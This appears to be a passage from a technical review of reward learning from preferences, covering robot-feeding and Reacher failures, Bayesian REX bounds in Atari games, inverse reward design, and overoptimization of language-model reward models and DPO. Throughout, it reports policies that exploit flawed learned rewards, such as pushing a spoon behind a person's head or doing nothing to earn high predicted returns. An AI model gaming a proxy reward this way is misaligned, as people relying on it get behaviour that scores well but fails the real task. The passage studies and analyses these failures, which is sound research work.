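In Feeding, every successful motion brings the spoon to the mouth from the front, and the data are unlikely to include a spoon behind the person's head. The reward model could therefore fit the comparisons using either absolute or signed distance. Absolute distance is how far the spoon is from the mouth in any direction. Signed distance is positive in front of the mouth, zero at the mouth and negative behind it. The table scores three illustrative positions by each measure, and lower values get higher scores.

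| Spoon position | Score by absolute distance | Score by signed distance |
|---|---|---|
| 30 cm in front of the mouth | −30 | −30 |
| 5 cm in front of the mouth | −5 | −5 |
| 15 cm behind the mouth | −15 | +15 |

Both measures rank the first two positions in the same order, so comparing those positions can't show which measure the network has learned. The third position is worse than the second by absolute distance but the best of the three by signed distance. A policy trained on signed distance has no incentive to stop at the mouth, because every further centimeter raises the score.

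The reward model had learned the signed distance. The optimized robot moved the spoon into the person's head and even behind it. Tien and colleagues checked the cause by measuring how the learned reward responded to small changes in each input along the robot's path. Its response to the spoon's position stayed almost constant, but with a correct reward, that response would change sign once the spoon passed the mouth.

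This resembles the straight-line extrapolation that Xu and colleagues found in ReLU networks. Such extrapolation suited T-REX's running robots, whose true reward kept rising with speed. In Feeding, the goal is a point in space, so a trend that is correct on one side of the goal is wrong on the other.

### Accuracy compared with success

In the table below, policy A is trained on the reward learned from the largest dataset, and policy B on the true reward. The last two columns show the learned reward's score for each policy.

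| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success of policy A | Success of policy B | Learned score of A | Learned score of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% | 277.2 | 124.0 |
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% | 45.0 | 3.4 |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% | 16.6 | 10.3 |

The accuracy figures come from motions that Tien and colleagues held back from training but generated in the same way. The figures therefore measure how well the reward model ranks noisy versions of the expert, but policy A does not behave like a noisy expert.

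The last two columns rule out weak training as the main explanation for the failure. If the learned reward were sound and reinforcement learning had failed to find the behavior it favors, the reward would score policy B higher. Instead, it scored policy A higher in all three tasks and at every dataset size. In Feeding, a stronger optimizer would look for behavior that scores above 277, while the policy that actually feeds people scores 124.

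The same check had a different result for HalfCheetah, one of the running robots from the T-REX experiments. With the largest dataset, policy A succeeded 33% of the time, compared with 86% for policy B. But policy B scored 816 under the learned reward and policy A scored 191, so the failure was mostly due to the optimization. Tien and colleagues attribute the better reward to the simplicity of the task, in which the true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, one of the learned reward's inputs.

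Adding more comparisons helped in some tasks more than others. In Feeding, success rose from 5.7% with the smallest dataset to 43.7% and then 60.3% with larger ones. In Itch Scratching, it never exceeded 1.3%. In Reacher, increasing the number of comparisons from 7,140 to 52,326 raised test accuracy slightly and success from 5.3% to 10.0%, but the average true reward fell from −11.9 to −42.7.

The Reacher policy folded its arm and spun very fast. The learned reward correctly ranked a folded arm below one that reached the target, but it also gave a small bonus for rotation speed. Suppose the bonus is 0.01 times the speed, and speeds in the rated data stay below 5. The bonus then adds less than 0.05, so it seldom changes which of two motions scores higher. At a speed of 200, it adds 2 at every step. If the target is never more than one unit away, that is more than the arm can gain by reaching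 it.

In Itch Scratching, the reward model put too much weight on the motor commands for two joints, and the robot turned the last section of its arm in circles near the itch. Tien and colleagues also tested linear reward models, which put a large weight on contact force. All successful motions had involved touching the person, while in most failures the robot had dropped the food or swung its arm through empty air. When trained to maximize these linear rewards, the feeding robot pressed on the person's head and torso, and the scratching robot pressed its tool against its own base.

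### Distractors, label errors and missing information

Distractor features are inputs that have no effect on the true reward but correlate with it in the rated data. In Reacher, they include the joint angles and rotation speeds. Performance fell almost in proportion to the number of distractors in the input, and removing all of them greatly improved it.

Removing irrelevant inputs did not help in Feeding, because the signed-distance error involves a feature that the true reward uses, the spoon's position relative to the mouth. A reward learned without any irrelevant inputs could still send the spoon behind the head.

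In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) built an extreme case of a distractor. A simulated robot had to handle the larger of two cubes, and within each task the larger cube always had the same color during training. In the pulling task with camera images, a standard reward model ranked 100% of familiar pairs correctly but only 5.3% after the colors were swapped, so it had learned to rely almost entirely on color.

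Training one model on four tasks, two with a larger red cube and two with a larger blue one, raised that figure to 58.7%. Adding a stated reason to each comparison ("the cube is larger") raised it to 98.0%. Hwang and colleagues' method isolates the part of the model's internal representation that matches the reason and trains that part to explain the choice. In tests without images, raising the number of comparisons per task from 200 to 2,000 barely helped the models that lacked this step. However, they generated the reasons automatically, and people's explanations may be less consistent.

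Wrong labels also hurt performance. In one of Tien and colleagues' tests, a simulated user mislabeled just under 3% of pairs. With these errors, a larger dataset led to a worse policy, although the share of wrong labels hardly changed. Labeling errors and distractors together caused a large drop in performance in Feeding.

When the reward model had no information about how much food had been eaten or spilled, the robot brought the spoon close to the mouth but did not keep the food on it. Itch Scratching had a similar problem, although the network received all the measurements needed to identify a scratch. A scratch counts only if the tool touches the right area, has moved since the last contact and does not press too hard, and the network failed to combine the measurements to work this out. Performance rose sharply when Tien and colleagues added an input that directly indicated whether a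 scratch had occurred.

The effect of network size depended on the task and the amount of data. With the largest dataset, performance in Feeding improved steadily as the network grew, while in Reacher it first improved and then fell below that of the smallest network. With the smallest dataset, larger networks did worse.

### Measuring the move away from the rated data

Tien and colleagues also estimated how far each optimized policy had moved from the rated data. They trained a classifier to distinguish the policy's states and actions from those in the reward model's training set, then used its outputs to estimate the KL divergence in both directions. The usual penalty measures divergence from a reference policy instead of from the rated data.

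| Task | Change | Estimated divergence before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeding | Hide the food from the reward model | 4.7 | 45.7 |
| Feeding | Add label errors | 4.7 | 13.2 |
| Feeding | Remove distractors | 4.7 | 7.0 |
| Itch Scratching | Remove distractors | 18.7 | 8.6 |
| Itch Scratching | Remove the scratch indicator | 8.6 | 15.6 |

Most changes that hurt performance also pushed the policy further from the data. One exception was Reacher with the largest dataset, where label errors slightly reduced the estimated distance, from 7.4 to 6.7.

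A second measure, EPIC, compares the learned reward directly with the true one, ignoring differences that cannot change the best policy. Zero means the two are equivalent. A larger network was closer to the true reward than a smaller one on the rated data (0.210 against 0.233), but further from it on the states the policies visited during training (0.707 against 0.598). Rewards trained with label errors in Feeding showed the same reversal when compared with rewards trained without them. A developer who chose between these models by their fit to the rated data would have picked the one that was less accurate on the states the policies visited.

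Hiding the food raised the distance on the rated data from 0.165 to 0.684, so in this case an ordinary check would have revealed the problem before any optimization.

### Attempts to repair the reward

Tien and colleagues penalized the policy for leaving the rated data by subtracting the classifier's divergence estimate from the learned reward. They tried weights from 0.01 to 10, but none helped, and performance got worse. They suggest that the penalty gave the policy another learned function to exploit, since the classifier stayed fixed during training. The KL penalty used for language models avoids this weakness because it is computed directly from the probabilities that the two policies assign to a response.

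Fifty rounds of collecting new labels on the policy's own behavior did not fix the reward either. Test error stayed very low, and the policy still performed poorly.

In one Feeding test, a person steered the robot through 20 deliberately varied motions: eight successes, seven failures and five in which it spilled some of the food. These led to better policies than 20 noise-generated motions, although 120 noise-generated motions came close. Even with motions steered by a person, performance depended on which inputs the reward model received.

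The compared clips also need to include bad behavior, as McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) found with HalfCheetah in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*. They learned a reward while a first policy trained on it, then froze the reward and used it to train new policies from scratch. Training the first policy for up to 8 million steps instead of 1 million, with 2,000 comparisons in both cases, made that policy better but the new ones worse. A reward can therefore appear to work for the policy it was learned with and still fail for others. After the longer training, most of the compared clips showed good running, and few showed the transition from bad to good. McKinney and colleagues suggest that this is why the reward gave poor guidance to an untrained policy.

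Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, tried to get more out of a fixed collection of recorded behavior. They built six small grid-world tasks with misleading correlations. In several of them, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when it moves. Good recordings end with the agent standing still at the goal, so calm water predicts success, but the agent can calm the water by stopping anywhere. They limited low-reward behavior to at most 10% of the recordings, to imitate settings where failures have serious consequences and are therefore rare.

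Their method, IMPEC, picks the recording whose rank would reduce the reward model's uncertainty the most, then collects comparisons until it has found the recording's place in an ordered list. In a list of 29 recordings, about five comparisons are enough to place a new one, and its position implies how it compares with all 29. However, one wrong answer can make many of these implied comparisons wrong.

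IMPEC failed in 2 of 25 runs, compared with 6 of 25 for random comparisons, though the difference could be chance (p = 0.082). Choosing informative pairs without building an ordered list also failed in 6 of 25 runs, so selecting uncertain pairs did not help on its own. Random comparisons became as stable as IMPEC only with 1,500 labels, five times IMPEC's total of 300. Every method did poorly on one task, finding the correct door.

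Another approach is for the robot to work out what it could not learn from the data and ask about that. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, used the fact that people control some aspects of a demonstration more carefully than others. If a robot's distance from a laptop varies widely between demonstrations, the person either did not care about it or was not paying attention to it. The robot names the neglected feature and asks for new demonstrations that take it into account.

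*Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), a follow-up by the same researchers, uses comparison questions instead. Its method discards what the demonstrations implied about neglected features and assumes that features a language model judges irrelevant have weights near zero. After five questions in simulation, its rewards performed 13.0% better than those from a standard method for choosing questions. In a kitchen test, the planned task was to carry a knife past a cat, represented by a box. When the demonstrations had neglected the cat, the standard method still brought the knife much closer to it after ten questions than the new method did.

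Both methods start from a fixed list of features and learn one weight for each. This protects against distractors, but it might not have prevented the feeding robot's failure. If the list contains the signed distance but not the absolute distance, no weight can express that the spoon should stop at the mouth.

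## Beam Rider and Breakout: keeping many possible rewards instead of one

The feeding robot was trained on one learned reward, but other rewards that fit the same comparisons would have trained it to stop the spoon at the mouth. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) proposed keeping many such rewards. Its method, Bayesian REX, samples thousands of reward functions that fit a ranking of demonstrations and computes a policy's return under each. If the returns differ widely, the ranking isn't enough to tell whether the policy is good.

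In Atari games, this check flagged a policy that earned a high predicted return by doing nothing, but it also rated an excellent policy below one that never started playing.

### Sampling rewards that fit a ranking

Bayesian inference gives each candidate reward a probability proportional to how plausible it was beforehand multiplied by how well it explains the data. Earlier Bayesian methods used unranked demonstrations as data and calculated how likely a good player would be to choose each demonstrated action, which requires finding the best policy for every candidate. In an Atari game, this takes more than 10 hours of training per candidate, so 100,000 candidates would take over a century.

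Bayesian REX uses comparisons between demonstrations as data. Like T-REX, it sums the rewards that a candidate reward function predicts over each demonstration and applies the Bradley–Terry formula to the totals. It can therefore evaluate a candidate without training a policy.

A second saving comes from making the reward linear. Brown and colleagues first train a network to condense each game state into 64 numbers, called an embedding, and then freeze the network. The reward is a weighted sum of those numbers:

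reward of state s = w · φ(s),

where φ(s) is the embedding and w is a list of 64 weights. Only the weights differ between candidates. A demonstration's total reward is therefore w multiplied by the sum of its embeddings, which never changes and can be stored. With 12 demonstrations of 1,000 states each, a fully adjustable network would have to process 12,000 states for every candidate. The linear version processes them once and then needs only 12 × 64 = 768 multiplications per candidate.

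The sampler, a Markov chain Monte Carlo procedure, starts from random weights and repeatedly proposes a small change. It always accepts a change that makes the observed comparisons more probable. If a change makes them half as probable, it accepts the change half the time. In the long run, it visits each set of weights in proportion to that set's probability. With 66 comparisons, a laptop generated 100,000 candidates in about five minutes.

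Evaluating a policy takes just as little computation. Brown and colleagues run the policy for 100 games, average its summed embeddings, and multiply the result by each sampled set of weights, which gives one predicted return per sampled reward. They report the mean of these returns and the 5th percentile, known in finance as the value-at-risk (0.05-VaR). The policy does better than this value under 95% of the sampled rewards, so the value serves as a lower bound on performance.

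The mean return doesn't show how much the sampled rewards disagree. Suppose the comparisons leave the weight on one feature anywhere between −0.1 and 0.3, with all values equally likely. A policy whose total for that feature is 10 has a mean return of 1 and a lower bound (5th percentile) of −0.8. If the total is 1,000, the mean is 100 and the bound is −80. The uncertainty about the weight is the same in both cases, but the second policy accumulates more of a feature whose weight could be positive or negative.

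### Beam Rider: a high average for doing nothing

Brown and colleagues evaluated five policies on the shooting game Beam Rider. Four of them, A to D, were saved at successive stages of training on the true score, and the fifth never pressed a button.

| Policy | Mean predicted return | Lower bound | True score | Game length in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 17.1 | 7.9 | 480.6 | 1,373 |
| B | 22.7 | 11.9 | 703.4 | 1,413 |
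| C | 45.5 | 24.9 | 1,828.5 | 2,390 |
| D | 57.6 | 31.5 | 2,586.7 | 2,965 |
| Does nothing | 102.5 | −1,557.1 | 0 | 99,994 |

The mean and the bound both rank A to D correctly. The do-nothing policy has the highest mean because its game continues until the emulator times out. It earns about 0.001 per step, roughly a nineteenth of what D earns, but for 34 times as long. T-REX and D-REX had a similar problem with rewards for staying alive.

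The lower bound is about −0.016 per step. Over a game as long as D's, it would total about −46, which is already below A's bound. The actual game is 34 times as long, which multiplies that total by 34. A developer who looked only at the mean would have picked the worst of the five policies.

Game length doesn't explain all of the method's success. One of the researchers recorded four demonstrations of Beam Rider, each 1,000 steps long: good play, poor play, shooting while trying to miss, and flying into enemy fire. Both measures ranked them in the right order. In Space Invaders, by contrast, a player who hid behind a barrier and scored nothing, but survived longer, got a higher bound than one who shot some aliens and scored 315. When Brown and colleagues compared only the first 600 steps, the three highest-scoring demonstrations also had the three highest means.

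### Breakout: a low bound for the best policy

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball to knock out rows of bricks. The policy in the second-to-last row below was trained on the most probable reward in the sample. The do-nothing policy never releases the ball.

| Policy | True score | Mean, original ranking | Bound, original ranking | Mean, two examples added | Bound, two examples added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
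| A | 1.9 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| B | 15.8 | 6.3 | 3.7 | 8.7 | 5.5 |
| C | 27.7 | 10.6 | 5.8 | 18.3 | 12.1 |
| D | 41.2 | 13.9 | 6.2 | 26.3 | 17.1 |
| Trained on the learned reward | 401.0 | 98.2 | −370.2 | 606.8 | 289.1 |
| Does nothing | 0 | 41.2 | 1.0 | −5.0 | −13.5 |

The best demonstration scored 32, so the policy trained on the learned reward was a large, real improvement. But with the original ranking, it had by far the lowest bound, and a developer who chose by the bound would have picked D, which scored about a tenth as much. Ranking by the mean put the best policy first but the do-nothing policy second.

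Brown and colleagues offer a likely explanation. None of the demonstrations reached the top rows of bricks, so the ranking didn't rule out the possibility that a player should hit only the lower ones. A person who knows the game would dismiss that idea, but the sampler uses only the comparisons and the embedding.

The spread of a policy's predicted returns depends on how loosely the comparisons constrain the weights and on how large the policy's feature totals are. It doesn't depend on whether the true reward rises or falls as those totals grow. A policy that clears the top rows and one that exploits a loophole can therefore both have a low bound, since both go beyond the demonstrations. Optimization tends to find both kinds of policy because it selects for high predicted returns wherever they occur.

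To fix this, Brown and colleagues added two games to the 12 demonstrations. They ranked the trained policy's game above all the demonstrations and the do-nothing policy's game below them. After they ran the sampler again, the trained policy's bound rose to 289.1 and the do-nothing policy's fell to −13.5. All six policies were then in the right order by either measure.

Anyone watching the two games could have supplied these labels, so the low bound was a useful sign that someone should look, though rejecting policies because of it would have been harmful. The repair also requires a policy that already exists and can run without causing harm, which is true in a video game but may not be true of a robot holding a knife.

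### When all the sampled rewards share a mistake

A bad policy is harder to notice when its bound is high, as happened in Seaquest, a submarine game. The do-nothing policy had a mean of 2,471.6 and a bound of 842.5, while no policy that played the game had a bound above 25.4. At least 95% of the sampled rewards therefore gave doing nothing a high score. Adding one recording of this policy, ranked last, lowered its bound to −578.2.

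Brown and colleagues state that their bounds are safe only under three assumptions: the embedding contains good features, the sampler moves quickly through the possible weights, and the comparisons are accurate. If the sampler has explored only part of their range, the rewards it missed can't lower the bound. A wrong comparison makes the correct weights look less probable.

The assumption about features is the hardest to check. If two states have the same embedding, every set of weights gives them the same reward. If people would value those states differently, every sampled reward has the same error, and the agreement looks like confidence. Further comparisons can't correct this while the embedding is frozen. For example, if the feeding robot's embedding had contained only the signed distance from spoon to mouth, a spoon behind the person's head would have received a high bound.

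To make the embedding richer, Brown and colleagues trained it on four prediction tasks in addition to the ranking. From the embeddings, the network predicted which action links two states, what happens next, how many steps separate two moments, and what the screen looks like. These tasks need no ratings, but without the ranking, policies trained on the resulting rewards scored zero in Enduro and under 200 in Beam Rider. When the training combined the four tasks with the ranking, the policies beat the best demonstration in all five games tested.

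Even so, training an embedding on one set of data may do little to make it represent what matters elsewhere. *Benchmarking the Neural Linear Model for Regression* (2019) points out that when a model puts a Bayesian linear layer on top of learned features, standard training does not encourage the network to learn features that help estimate uncertainty away from the data. *Uncertainty-Aware (UNA) Bases for Deep Bayesian Regression Using Multi-Headed Auxiliary Networks* (2020) found that the uncertainty estimates of such models can fail to distinguish regions with plenty of data from regions with little.

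Results from an earlier version of Bayesian REX suggest that the method depends heavily on the embedding. *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences* (Brown and Niekum, 2019) used features trained only on the ranking. In Breakout, it correctly ranked the policy trained on the most probable reward above doing nothing, with bounds of 75.7 and −134.9. In Enduro, the equivalent trained policy had the highest true score of the six compared but the lowest bound. The later version ranked its best Enduro policy first. These differences may not all come from the features, because the two versions also scaled the weights differently and let the do-nothing policy play Breakout for different lengths of time.

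Brown and colleagues also compared Bayesian REX with two other popular ways to estimate uncertainty. One was dropout, which repeats a prediction with random parts of the network switched off. It gave the do-nothing policy a bound of 3,912 in Breakout and 10,479 in Seaquest, far above the bounds for any policy that played. The other was an ensemble of five T-REX networks, an approach that researchers later applied to language models. It gave the do-nothing policy by far the lowest bound in Seaquest, perhaps because each network had learned its own features. But in Beam Rider the ensemble's bound was lower for D than for A, although D scored more than five times as much.

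Another test in Beam Rider compared three policies over 2,000 steps each, so game length could not affect the result.

| Policy | Mean | Lower bound | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the true score | 36.7 | 19.5 | 2,135.2 |
| Trained on the most probable sampled reward | 68.1 | 38.1 | 649.4 |
| Dodges left and right between the enemies' lines of fire | 28.8 | 10.2 | 2.2 |

Ranking by the bound correctly put the dodging trick last of the three. But the bound for the policy trained on a sampled reward was almost twice as high as the bound for a policy whose true score was three times as high. All the sampled rewards use the same 64 features and fit the same comparisons, so a policy trained to score highly under one of them will probably score highly under most of the others. The bound is therefore weaker evidence about a policy optimized against the sampled rewards than about one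 obtained another way.

A newer method, from *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026), tracks uncertainty along 200 directions in the weights of the whole network, not just the last layer, and updates the estimate after each comparison. On 12 simulated control tasks, it was over 40 times faster than sampling the last layer, which requires running a long chain again for every new comparison. Zhou and Biyik used small networks in their main experiments and left for future work whether the sampled rewards can reduce reward hacking, in which a policy scores highly without doing what people want.

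### Caution toward terrain the designer never saw

Bayesian REX treats a ranking as evidence about the true reward. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) had already treated hand-written rewards the same way. A designer checks a written reward in particular settings, so it is good evidence about the true reward in those settings but poor evidence about it in others.

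In one example, a designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and prefer dirt paths to grass. The training map contains only dirt, grass and the target, but the robot later encounters lava. The written reward provides no useful guidance about lava, so a robot that follows it literally may drive straight through.

The method assumes that designers tend to choose rewards that produce good behavior in training:

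P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true reward of the resulting behavior in training).

Here β stands for the designer's skill. Since the training map has no lava, a true reward that heavily penalizes lava explains the designer's choice as well as one that ignores it. Both stay in the sample, and the robot plans for the worst case among the sampled rewards. In simulated grid worlds, this made the robot avoid the lava.

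Planning for the worst case needs a point of comparison. If the designer encodes the features so that they are all zero for one action, that action earns zero under every sampled reward. The planner will then choose it unless some alternative has a positive reward under all of them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried several reference points and got the best results by setting the average features of the training behavior to zero. The robot then judged each route by whether it might be worse than what it did in training.

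The robot also avoided lava in a version with no lava feature, where each patch of ground produced 50 sensor readings whose distribution depended on the terrain. Caution worked well when the written reward was a weighted sum of the raw readings, but much less well when it used the output of a classifier trained to recognize dirt, grass and target. Such a classifier can label lava as target, and any reward that depends only on the label then gives lava the same value as target. Bayesian REX has the same weakness when its embedding lacks a relevant feature.

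Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot this cautious would also avoid an unexpected pot of gold. The top rows of bricks in Breakout were a similar unexpected reward.

A less extreme approach is to balance the average against the bad outcomes. *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2020) introduced an objective for this, and Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, made it work with ordinary reinforcement learning:

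λ × mean return + (1 − λ) × average return under the worst few percent of rewards.

The second term is the conditional value-at-risk, which averages the returns below the 5th percentile. The percentile itself is the same whether those returns are slightly worse or catastrophic.

Javed and colleagues tested the objective on a simulated robot arm whose demonstrations never entered a certain region of the table. The weights that Bayesian REX sampled for that region ranged from −1 to +1, with a slightly positive average in this run. A policy trained on the mean reward spent 13.5 steps per episode in the region and 94.5 at the target, while the cautious policy spent 1.7 and 102.0. Avoiding the region did no harm in this test, but the cautious policy would have missed anything valuable there. They also had to choose λ, and training sometimes became unstable when λ was close to zero.

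A system can ask for feedback on whatever is uncertain instead of avoiding it, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected this feedback to be essential. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) describes a method that starts with a flawed written reward, trains a policy on it and collects comparisons between that policy's behavior and a reference policy's. The method then learns a correction to the reward, retrains the policy and repeats. When the written reward ranks a pair wrongly, the correction is trained to favor lowering the worse behavior's reward over raising the better one's.

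Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested this on four simulated tasks, with comparisons generated from the true reward. In one, the written reward for managing a pandemic left out the political damage lockdowns cause, so the first policy kept strict rules in place even when infections were low. After the corrections, the policies outperformed the reference policy in all four tasks. In a task about giving insulin to patients with diabetes, however, optimizing the repaired reward for longer than during the repair eventually made the policy worse.

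## Language models optimized against a stand-in for human raters

A chatbot's reply, unlike a video game playthrough, has no exact score to check a learned reward against. Its true reward is what people think of it, and measuring that throughout many training runs would take a very large number of ratings. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI instead used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They could query it as often as they liked, and they found that the gold score rose at first and then fell as optimization continued.

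### A reward model in place of people

Gao and colleagues used the setup of InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model for following written instructions. Their gold model was that project's reward model, which had 6 billion parameters. A policy with 1.2 billion parameters wrote pairs of responses to the same prompt, and they always labeled the response with the higher gold score as preferred. They used 90,000 of the resulting 100,000 comparisons to train proxy reward models and the rest to test them. The proxies ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

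All the proxies were smaller than the gold model. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that this size gap imitates the real situation, in which human preferences are too complex for a reward model to capture completely.

Gao and colleagues shifted all scores so that the reference policy's average was 0, and scaled the gold scores to a standard deviation of 1. A response with a gold score of 1 therefore scores one standard deviation above the reference policy's average.

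### The rise and fall of the gold score

They optimized against each proxy in two ways, with best-of-n sampling and with reinforcement learning (PPO). If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the reference policy, these formulas fitted the average gold score R:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy and the optimization method. Roughly, α describes how quickly optimization improves results, and β describes how quickly that benefit shrinks.

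The best-of-n formula is a parabola, αd − βd², with slope α − 2βd. The slope is zero at d = α/(2β), where the gold score peaks at α²/(4β). The score returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the divergence. For example, if α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, or 6.25 nats, and the formula gives these scores:

| Responses drawn (n) | Divergence in nats | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
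| 4 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.99 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 1.15 |
| 1,400 | 6.25 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 1.16 |

In this example, 16 draws give about four fifths of the greatest possible gain. After the peak, the score falls so slowly that it would take about 200 billion draws to bring it back to zero.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 draws. They then ran the experiment with up to 60,000 draws, and the formula predicted the new gold scores well. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy scores.

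For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β log d, so the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1). The underlying formula can't be right for very small changes to the policy, because the slope becomes infinite as d approaches zero.

Reinforcement learning diverged much further from the reference policy than best-of-n did, both in raising the gold score and in later lowering it, so a divergence that is safe for reinforcement learning may be too much for best-of-n. Best-of-n always draws from the reference policy, and its divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. In reinforcement learning, each step starts from the policy that the previous step produced, and the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. The two methods looked more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted gold scores against proxy scores, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

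The curves are averages over many prompts, and the results for a single prompt can fluctuate. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?"

| Responses drawn | Answer with the highest proxy score | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something used for stirring or moving liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
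| 3,000 to 10,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

### What changed the curves

The gold score reached a higher peak with larger proxies because, for both methods, β fell smoothly as proxy size increased. In reinforcement learning, a single value of α fitted proxies of every size.

More comparisons also raised the gold score and reduced overoptimization, but Gao and colleagues found no equally simple formula for the effect. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Repeating the same data didn't help. The test loss was 0.686 after one pass through 2,000 comparisons and 0.684 after four, compared with 0.693 for guessing. One pass through 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655.

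Policy size mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimization than the smaller one because it started with a higher score. But its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was about the same.

At a given divergence, the KL penalty raised a policy's proxy score but did not improve its gold score, so the gap between the two widened. The penalty's effect on the gold score was like that of stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings, and they ran their other reinforcement learning experiments without the penalty.

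### Why the score falls instead of leveling off

Random error in the proxy could explain why the gold score rises more slowly than the proxy score. Suppose the proxy score equals the gold score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed around zero. Among responses with proxy score s, the average gold score is

s × gold variance / (gold variance + noise variance).

If the gold score and the noise have equal variance, responses with a proxy score of 4 have an average gold score of 2. With this kind of noise, half of the apparent gain is luck, but the average gold score still rises with the proxy score.

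Gao and colleagues think extrapolation mainly causes the fall. For instance, the proxy may keep rewarding longer responses well after the added length stops helping, much as the feeding robot's reward kept rising after the spoon had passed the mouth. They acknowledge that noise with a different distribution could also produce a decline.

Optimizing against an imperfect proxy doesn't necessarily make the true reward peak and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that is wrong by the same constant everywhere, which still ranks all responses correctly, so drawing more of them doesn't lower the true reward. The paper also cites theoretical work on selecting among a policy's responses, in which the true reward can rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. The outcome depends on how the proxy's errors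 relate to the responses that optimization favors, especially whether the errors are concentrated among the highest-scoring responses.

### The same pattern without a separate reward model

Many developers now skip the reward model and train the policy on the comparisons directly. The best-known method, direct preference optimization (DPO), takes the exact solution of the penalized objective, where β is the weight of the KL penalty, and solves it for the reward:

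r = β × log(policy's probability / reference probability) + a constant for each prompt.

Every policy therefore implies a reward, and DPO adjusts the policy until its implied rewards fit the comparisons under the Bradley–Terry formula. Two related methods, IPO and SLiC, replace the Bradley–Terry loss with other loss functions.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested all three methods on summaries of Reddit posts, using policies with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and seven penalty weights. They had no gold model, so in place of the gold score they used the win rate, which is how often GPT-4 preferred a policy's summaries to those in the dataset.

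The win rate rose and then fell as the divergence grew. The formula for reinforcement learning fitted this curve well, though a parabola in d had a similar error. The smallest policy started to overoptimize almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no decline with IPO. With weak penalties, the policies often did best after a quarter of one pass through the data, then got worse while they were still seeing new comparisons. The accuracy of a policy's implied reward was a poor predictor of its win rate. A correction for length changed the curve but did not prevent overoptimization.

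This is puzzling at first, because these methods never use a reward model to score unfamiliar responses. Rafailov and colleagues' explanation is that the comparisons don't determine the policy's probabilities for other responses. The loss depends only on how the preferred response's probability has changed relative to the rejected one's. Suppose the preferred response falls from 10% to 5% and the rejected one from 4% to 2%. Both have halved, so the loss is unchanged, but 7 percentage points of probability have moved to responses that nobody compared.

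This happened in a small artificial task with a single comparison between two sequences of choices. All three methods made both sequences less likely and gave substantial probability to sequences that were not in the data. A separate reward model may score unrated responses wrongly, and training then shifts the policy toward the ones with high scores. In direct training, the gap in the data affects the policy's probabilities immediately.

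### How much improvement the comparisons can support

Gao and colleagues had left open how the attainable gold score depends on the number of comparisons. Three researchers at MIT proposed an answer in September 2026. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proved that in a simplified model the average gain over the reference policy is at most

σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

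Here M is the number of comparisons, K is the divergence the policy is allowed, and σ is the standard deviation of the gold reward across responses. The overlap between prompts, p, is the chance that a given response is a possible answer to a new prompt. If p is high, ratings for one prompt are useful for many others.

The model makes strong assumptions. The set of possible responses is fixed, and the gold reward of each is drawn independently from the same normal distribution. The reference policy chooses responses without regard to reward. Whoever selects the pairs for comparison knows neither the rewards nor the later prompts. Because the rewards are independent, knowing that one response is good doesn't help predict the reward of any other, so the expected reward of a response that no one has compared is exactly the average.

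The formula combines two separate limits, one from divergence and one from data.

To derive the limit from divergence, let G be the gap between the chosen response's reward and the average. Under the reference policy, G is normally distributed around zero, so for any positive number t the average of exp(tG) is at most exp(t²σ²/2). A standard inequality connects this to the optimized policy. It states that the average of any quantity under a new distribution is at most the KL divergence plus the logarithm of the average of its exponential under the old one. Applied to tG, this gives

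t × average gain ≤ K + t²σ²/2.

Dividing by t gives a limit of K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive t. This limit is tightest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). Intuitively, a policy that rarely departs from the reference policy's choices can't pick out very unusual rewards. The square root also matches the early part of the best-of-n curve, where the gold score rises in proportion to d.

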